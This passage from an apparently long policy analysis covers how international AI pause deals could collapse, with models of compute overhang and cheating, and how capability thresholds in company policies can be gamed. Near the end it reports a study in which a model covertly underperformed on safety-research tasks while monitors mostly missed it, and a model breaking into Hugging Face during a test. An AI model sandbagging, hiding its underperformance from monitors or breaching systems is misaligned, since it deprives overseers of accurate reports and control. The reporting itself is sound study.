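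The AI Futures Project prefers to add chips partly because it expects this to produce safer systems. A developer with plenty of computing power can use large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check. One with fewer chips may need more efficient models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that adding computing power is good when countries are cooperating, as long as they prepare for a breakdown. Davidson agrees that the safety advantage is large but isn't sure which approach is better.

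His main argument for starting with a hardware limit is that governments could relax it later, bringing more chips into use if the efficient models turned out to be hard to make safe. Imposing the limit later would mean scrapping very expensive data centres, and their owners would fight it.

Unlike data centres, though, new methods can't be destroyed, and more efficient ones could eventually let a small secret project build dangerous AI. Davidson would reduce this risk by improving security and favouring methods that work only on very large numbers of chips. A hardware limit would probably make a sudden breakdown of the agreement between the two largest countries less dangerous, but secret projects would become a greater concern over time.

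Finke's proposed cap doesn't solve the chip problem either, because companies could keep adding chips to serve customers.

### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

Gan uses a mathematical model to work out how long two rivals would have a reason to keep a pause. The key quantity is the response window, the time a country has to discover that its rival has secretly restarted and to respond.

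One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up and has less and less to copy, so it slows down. If u is the amount of progress it gets from copying for each unit from its own research, then

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

When u is 4, the result is about 2, so a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close. (Gan's full model, in which AI also speeds up research, gives the same 12 months.)

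Now suppose both countries pause, and the follower later restarts in secret. The leader has at most 12 months to find out and restart too. The gap between their best models stays the same throughout the pause, but both countries keep adding chips. The later the follower restarts, the faster it can cross the gap:

| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
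| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The next part of the model asks whether cheating pays. In the example, each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the deal and 1 point if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts and both get 1. Cheating therefore pays unless the chance of being caught in time is at least

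(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 0.32, or 32%.

If inspectors would make an average of m discoveries a month and the response window is w months, the chance of at least one discovery in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring the countries need.

Monitoring also has to be worthwhile for both countries. It lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m points, and keeping the deal is worth 1.5 points more than racing before that loss is subtracted. Both countries therefore have a reason to keep the deal only while the m they need is at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. In this example, that requires a window of at least 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9.

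| Change to the example | Shortest window that works | Last month the deal holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 6.89 months, plus 2 to restart | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | never holds |

Matching safety research helps because it makes keeping the deal safer and therefore more valuable. Gan assumes it lowers the chance of catastrophe under the deal from 10% to 6.8%.

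Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months. Month 31.8, unlike the other dates, is the point from which a cheating follower would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted anyway. This removes part of the usual last-period problem, because a government gains little by cheating just before the end if it needs several months to benefit.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the points and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and writes that there is no evidence for the values the countries place on survival and winning. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's own judgements. The more general result that the window shrinks while computing power grows depends much less on these choices. If a treaty also froze the number of chips, the window in this model would stay at 12 months, which supports Davidson's case for limiting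 hardware.

The model also leaves out false alarms, repeated renewals and the military secrets that inspections might reveal. In the model, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for initially gives only a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time. That may be enough to make cheating a bad bet, but many governments would find it hard to trust a deal with a rival on those terms.

### Equal rivals have less time

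Plan A would deliberately bring China close to the United States in chips and methods. Davidson worries that if the deal then failed, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has today. In Gan's model, equality also makes the deal harder to keep. A follower six months behind with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so the deal in the example would never hold, though it could if monitoring cost half as much.

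If the two countries start level, a secret restart puts the cheater ahead immediately. The deal can then last only if a small lead isn't enough to win. Gan finds that the deal never holds if progress worth six months of full-speed work is decisive. It holds until month 12.4 if the cheater needs 12 months' worth, and until month 22.8 if it needs all 18. Plan A's second halt would last about five years, longer than the deal holds in any of these cases. The threat to destroy data centres might make the halt last longer, but Gan's model doesn't include one.

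Gan also tests what happens if governments believe a race would be extremely dangerous, in one version with an 80% chance of catastrophe if they race from the start. The leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable again. This is similar to Davidson's third objection, since in both cases the response could hurt the country that carries it out.

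### How likely is a deal to collapse?

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimated in July 2026 that an international slowdown or pause would have a 35–40% chance of dissolving or becoming badly weakened within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. In a comment on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the Plan A team put the chance at about 50% by 2040, and gave a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts by then without anyone noticing.

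A 35–40% risk over five years is about 8–10% a year. At that rate, the total risk by 2040 would be over 60%, so the team seems to expect a deal to become more stable once it has survived its first few years. Lifland thinks better AI would help countries develop technologies that stabilise the deal. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI could do little to enforce the deal at first but much more later, and reliable lie detection would make cheating harder to hide.

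Gan's model suggests the opposite, because the response window shrinks as chips accumulate. The risk could fall at first as inspectors improve their methods, then rise again as the overhang grows.

Lifland expects a complete halt to be somewhat less stable than Plan A, because the countries wouldn't have the help of the better AI systems that Plan A would allow. He isn't confident about this, and a halt could still be more stable because a ban on new training is easier to check than a limit that keeps changing.

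Past agreements don't settle the question. The Iran nuclear deal and the first testing pause each lost a main participant within three years, but the SALT missile limits lasted much longer. Lifland's estimate seems reasonable, and perhaps a little optimistic, because AI could give a cheater a much larger advantage than a few hundred extra missiles would have.

All these figures apply only if the countries sign a deal. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China on President Biden's National Security Council, calls that "extremely unlikely today" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026).

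### What a pause could achieve before it ended

A pause can be useful even if it collapses. Lifland argues that if Plan A dissolved after three years, people would already have used improved AI systems for alignment research and better decision-making. A complete halt of the same length would have given researchers as much time, but only older models to work with and study.

Monitoring equipment would also outlast the deal. According to the Astral Codex Ten account of Plan A, the technology for inspecting data centres would take one or two years to develop. The interview summary estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments that had built and tested this equipment could negotiate a second agreement much faster.

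They would also have had time to train inspectors, write emergency plans and learn to judge whether an AI system is safe. These institutions would be less useful if they needed months to decide and the next race lasted only weeks.

Gan's simulations suggest that the safety research alone could be very valuable. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start, 27% if both first pause for a year and keep doing safety research, and 7% if they do so for two years. These results account for a faster restart with more chips after the pause. But they assume that the danger ends as soon as the first country reaches the most advanced AI. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 79% after a two-year pause, compared with 99% in an immediate race.

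The simulations can't test Davidson's main worry because they don't treat speed as a danger in itself. In the model, part of the risk comes from each increase in ability, however fast it happens, and the rest comes from each month spent with a dangerous system. A faster race has fewer dangerous months, so its only disadvantage in the model is that people learn less about safety. In reality, developers in a one-month race would probably also skip tests and miss warning signs.

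### When is the gain worth the cost of a faster restart?

Suppose p₀ is the chance of catastrophe with no pause, p₁ the chance if the pause ends as planned, p₂ the chance if it collapses into a faster race, and c the chance that it collapses. Leaving aside the other costs of delay, a pause lowers the overall risk if

(1 − c) × p₁ + c × p₂ < p₀

If a collapse is worse than no pause at all, c has to be less than (p₀ − p₁) ÷ (p₂ − p₁). Davidson compares a world in which AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway with one in which the risk is 10%. The table adds a middle case. Its figures for planned endings and collapses are invented for illustration.

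| Risk with no pause | Risk if the pause ends as planned | Risk if it collapses | Highest chance of collapse at which a pause helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 70% | 56% |
| 99% | 50% | 99.5% | 99% |

If the risk is already 99%, a faster race can hardly make things worse, so almost any pause is worth trying. If it is 10%, a collapse could do a lot of harm. At Lifland's 35–40% chance of collapse, the pause in the top row would raise the overall risk from 10% to about 14–15%. (This treats a badly weakened deal as equivalent to a full collapse, which is probably too harsh.)

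Davidson gives a reason the harm could be so large when the starting risk is low. The risk might be only 10% because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion. Years of building data centres during a pause would remove that shortage, and the pause's collapse could then cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

Even a pause that is certain to collapse can lower the risk, if the safety research done during it reduces the danger by more than the faster restart adds. This is most likely in the first year or two, when researchers still have many obvious things to try and the overhang is small. Bostrom expects the gains from safety research to shrink after that, while chips that double every six months multiply 16-fold in two years and about 1,000-fold in five.

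Negotiators could make a collapse less harmful by limiting chips as well as training, and by requiring faster detection each year as the time to respond shrinks. Gan also suggests scheduling the restart earlier. This would leave less time for safety research, but both countries would resume together with a smaller overhang, instead of one restarting in secret with a larger overhang.

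## What happens when a limit ends at a capability threshold instead of a date?

Negotiators who set an end date for an AI pause have to guess, years ahead, what AI will be able to do by then. They could avoid guessing by using a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability at which an obligation starts or stops. AI companies have already put such thresholds in a contract, a charter and their safety policies, and in 2026 they weakened or abandoned several.

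### Starting an obligation or ending one

Most thresholds in AI policy start an obligation. A company might promise to add safeguards once its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. It then has a reason to find that the model can't do this yet, perhaps by testing it with poor tools or stopping the tests early.

If reaching the threshold ends an obligation, the incentive reverses. A company that escapes a limit once its model scores 70 on a test has a reason to train for that test, run it many times and report the best result. Suppose the model's true score is 68 and a single run can be off by 5 points either way. Without inventing data, a company could choose which run to report and claim 63 if it wanted a low score or 73 if it wanted a high one.

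A safety limit might end when AI becomes more capable for several reasons, even though more capable AI is usually more dangerous. The limit might apply only until AI reaches a dangerous level, when stricter rules take over. Governments might also want to wait until AI is good enough to help with safety research, or a company might want to be released from a promise once a rival has overtaken it.

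A complete halt bans training better models, so no model can reach the capability threshold that would end it unless someone breaks the rules or works outside them. Finke's conditions for relaxing limits avoid this problem because they depend on dates, incidents or progress in safety.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

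That definition was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes, the two companies had agreed on a financial definition in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a company could earn that much from narrow products or build AGI and lose money. The definition also covered profits the systems *could* generate, so the companies might still have had to argue about forecasts.

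Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, even though that decision would release it from obligations to Microsoft. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's licence for models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI still had a reason to want an early decision and Microsoft had a reason to want a late one.

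The panel arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

The companies may have made this change mainly for commercial reasons, since the same deal let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. But they also said they wanted more predictability, which dates provide. Only two companies had to agree, and both had a strong interest in avoiding a dispute. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would probably find it harder to agree on a definition, and choosing the wrong date could do them much more serious harm than a financial loss.

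### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its charter, first published in 2018, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise would start at a threshold, typically "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This trigger is a forecast, so no test could show that a project had met it. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a competitor was ahead and had values it could trust, then give up its own attempt. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", and OpenAI does not appear to have made any.

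*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of OpenAI's aims, omits the charter's promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't specify what would trigger them. Desmarais (2026) reports that the new document puts less emphasis on AGI and more on getting AI to many people. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise.

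### What happened to the promises to pause

In its earlier safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic 2026). The new version dropped the promise to pause but did not lower any existing protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

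The company's reason was competition. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while less careful rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before that happened.

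The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes two narrower promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
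- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation in a race. Anthropic might also struggle to show that it has a lead. Its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on a broad index of AI ability in early November 2026, but Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision entirely to the company.

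Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added a way to loosen these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

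### The first model to reach "Critical"

OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. In early August, it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a coming model called Astra, and it paused some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It also delayed the model's wider release (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*).

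OpenAI announced a two-week training pause on 18 August and also put its largest frontier run on hold. It required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing power they need (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With suitable tools, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them largely on its own.

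This is good evidence that a company will sometimes report a result that delays its work and costs it money. But this result was easier to report than some others would be. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which made the danger hard to dismiss, and OpenAI could add the better safeguards required at the Critical level within weeks. A company might be less willing to report a result that stopped its work for years.

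In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If this becomes a firm rule for every frontier run, companies will have less to gain by scoring just below a threshold.

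### An agreement that ended at 188 points

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The record was 174 in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, and Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. If an agreement ended when a model reached 188, it would last

(188 − 174) ÷ 14 = 1 year.

If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the agreement would last only six months. Governments would have the least time to prepare when AI was advancing fastest. A fixed one-year end date would give them the full year, but the best model could reach 202 by then.

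Progress is also uneven. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 in one release, a gain that would take more than four months on trend. A similar jump near 188 could end the agreement months earlier than expected.

If the agreement slowed progress to 7 points a year, it would last two years. A limit that ends at a capability threshold would therefore last longer the more it slowed progress.

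The negotiators would also have to decide which models count. If any model could end the agreement, a single developer outside it could end it for everyone, much as the escalator clauses in naval treaties let shipbuilding by outside countries loosen the limits. If only released models counted, a company could build a model well above 188 and choose when to end the agreement by releasing it.

### The hidden end date in a compute cap

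A fixed compute cap can stop preventing a particular capability without anyone deciding to end it, because better methods reduce the computing power needed. The time until developers can reach that capability under the cap is

t = ln(K) ÷ ln(g)

where K is how many times more computation the capability needs today than the cap allows, and g is the factor by which that need falls each year. If the capability needs 27 times the cap and the need falls threefold a year, t is 3 years. The estimate Carlsmith cites, a halving every eight months, is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year and gives 3.2 years.

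| Computation needed today | Need falls 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 27 times the cap | 4.8 years | 3 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times the cap | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

The same calculation applies to the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows training runs of up to 10²⁴ operations. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without monitoring.

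Governments could instead keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a global "pause button", suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise it. The panel would lower the cap when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than earlier models had needed. The European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament.

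Al Ramiah and colleagues don't want capability tests to trigger the pause itself, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. They think broad tests are good enough to adjust a compute cap if the cap includes a large safety margin. But the cap would have to fall by about two-thirds every year just to keep the same capability out of reach, and companies would fight each reduction.

### Why ability is hard to measure

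Once models solve nearly every problem on a test, it can no longer show which model is better. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A five-year agreement that began in July 2025 and relied on this test would have needed a new one after 14 months.

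An index of many tests stays useful longer than a single test because its managers can add harder ones. But their choice of tests affects the score, so they would have some power over when the agreement ended.

A company can also raise a score without making its model much more useful, for example by training it on problems similar to those in the test. The same model may score higher with better tools or more time to work, so even without cheating, a company can often choose the testing conditions that suit it.

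Companies sometimes underestimate their models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

A model may also perform below its ability. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, but about 16% on matched tasks presented as AI capabilities research. Astra did not reveal that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The experiment shows that a low score can be misleading, though it does not show that Astra hid its abilities in tests of dangerous capabilities.

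Some important abilities are hard to define at all. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if either of two things happens:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress reaches twice its normal speed, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

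The second test requires the company to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, keeping progress at its usual speed. The company concedes in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to turn into something people can measure.

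### Private tests, outside evaluators and a backstop date

Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring progress with something like the Epoch index, including some private tests to make it harder to game, since companies can't easily train for questions they have never seen. But a private test does not stop a model from underperforming, and a company might record the questions if evaluators ran the test on its computers. Evaluators would need secure access and a steady supply of new questions.

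Lifland and colleagues also want third parties to test models that companies use only internally. This is essential if the threshold starts an obligation, because a company could otherwise avoid it by keeping its best model private. The main job of the expert panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract was to check OpenAI's declaration that it had reached AGI. The panel did not need the power to test internal models for that job, because OpenAI had little reason to hide that it had reached AGI.

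Anthropic's policy requires outside review only after the company has made the most important judgement itself, which is whether a model is highly capable. If a risk report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must have the report reviewed by outsiders with no financial interest in the company. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request a review.

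The agreement should also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to show that its models were far enough from a dangerous threshold, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra when it could not rule out critical ability. Both companies treated doubt as a reason for caution. If reaching a threshold would *end* a limit, the company should have to prove that its model has done so, preferably in repeated tests by outsiders, so that one lucky result could not end the limit.

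A safety margin would help, but nobody knows how large to make it. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold margin in 2024 because testing was too immature to support a precise number.

Negotiators could also add a backstop date, so that a failed test or a deadlocked panel could not keep the limit in place forever. Microsoft's research rights and some of Iran's restrictions were set to end this way, on a date or after a finding by experts, whichever came first. But a backstop date does not help if the threshold is reached too early, so an AI agreement might also need a date before which the limit could not end.

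Suppose the limit ends at 188 points, but never before one year or after three:

| Progress per year | With the threshold alone | With both dates | Best score when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 4 years | 3 years | 184.5 |
| 7 points | 2 years | 2 years | 188 |
| 14 points | 1 year | 1 year | 188 |
| 28 points | 6 months | 1 year | 202 |

The earliest date guarantees governments a year to prepare, even if AI advances quickly or a company games the test. The latest date prevents the limit from becoming permanent, but companies could prepare for it by building up an overhang, as they could under an ordinary time limit.
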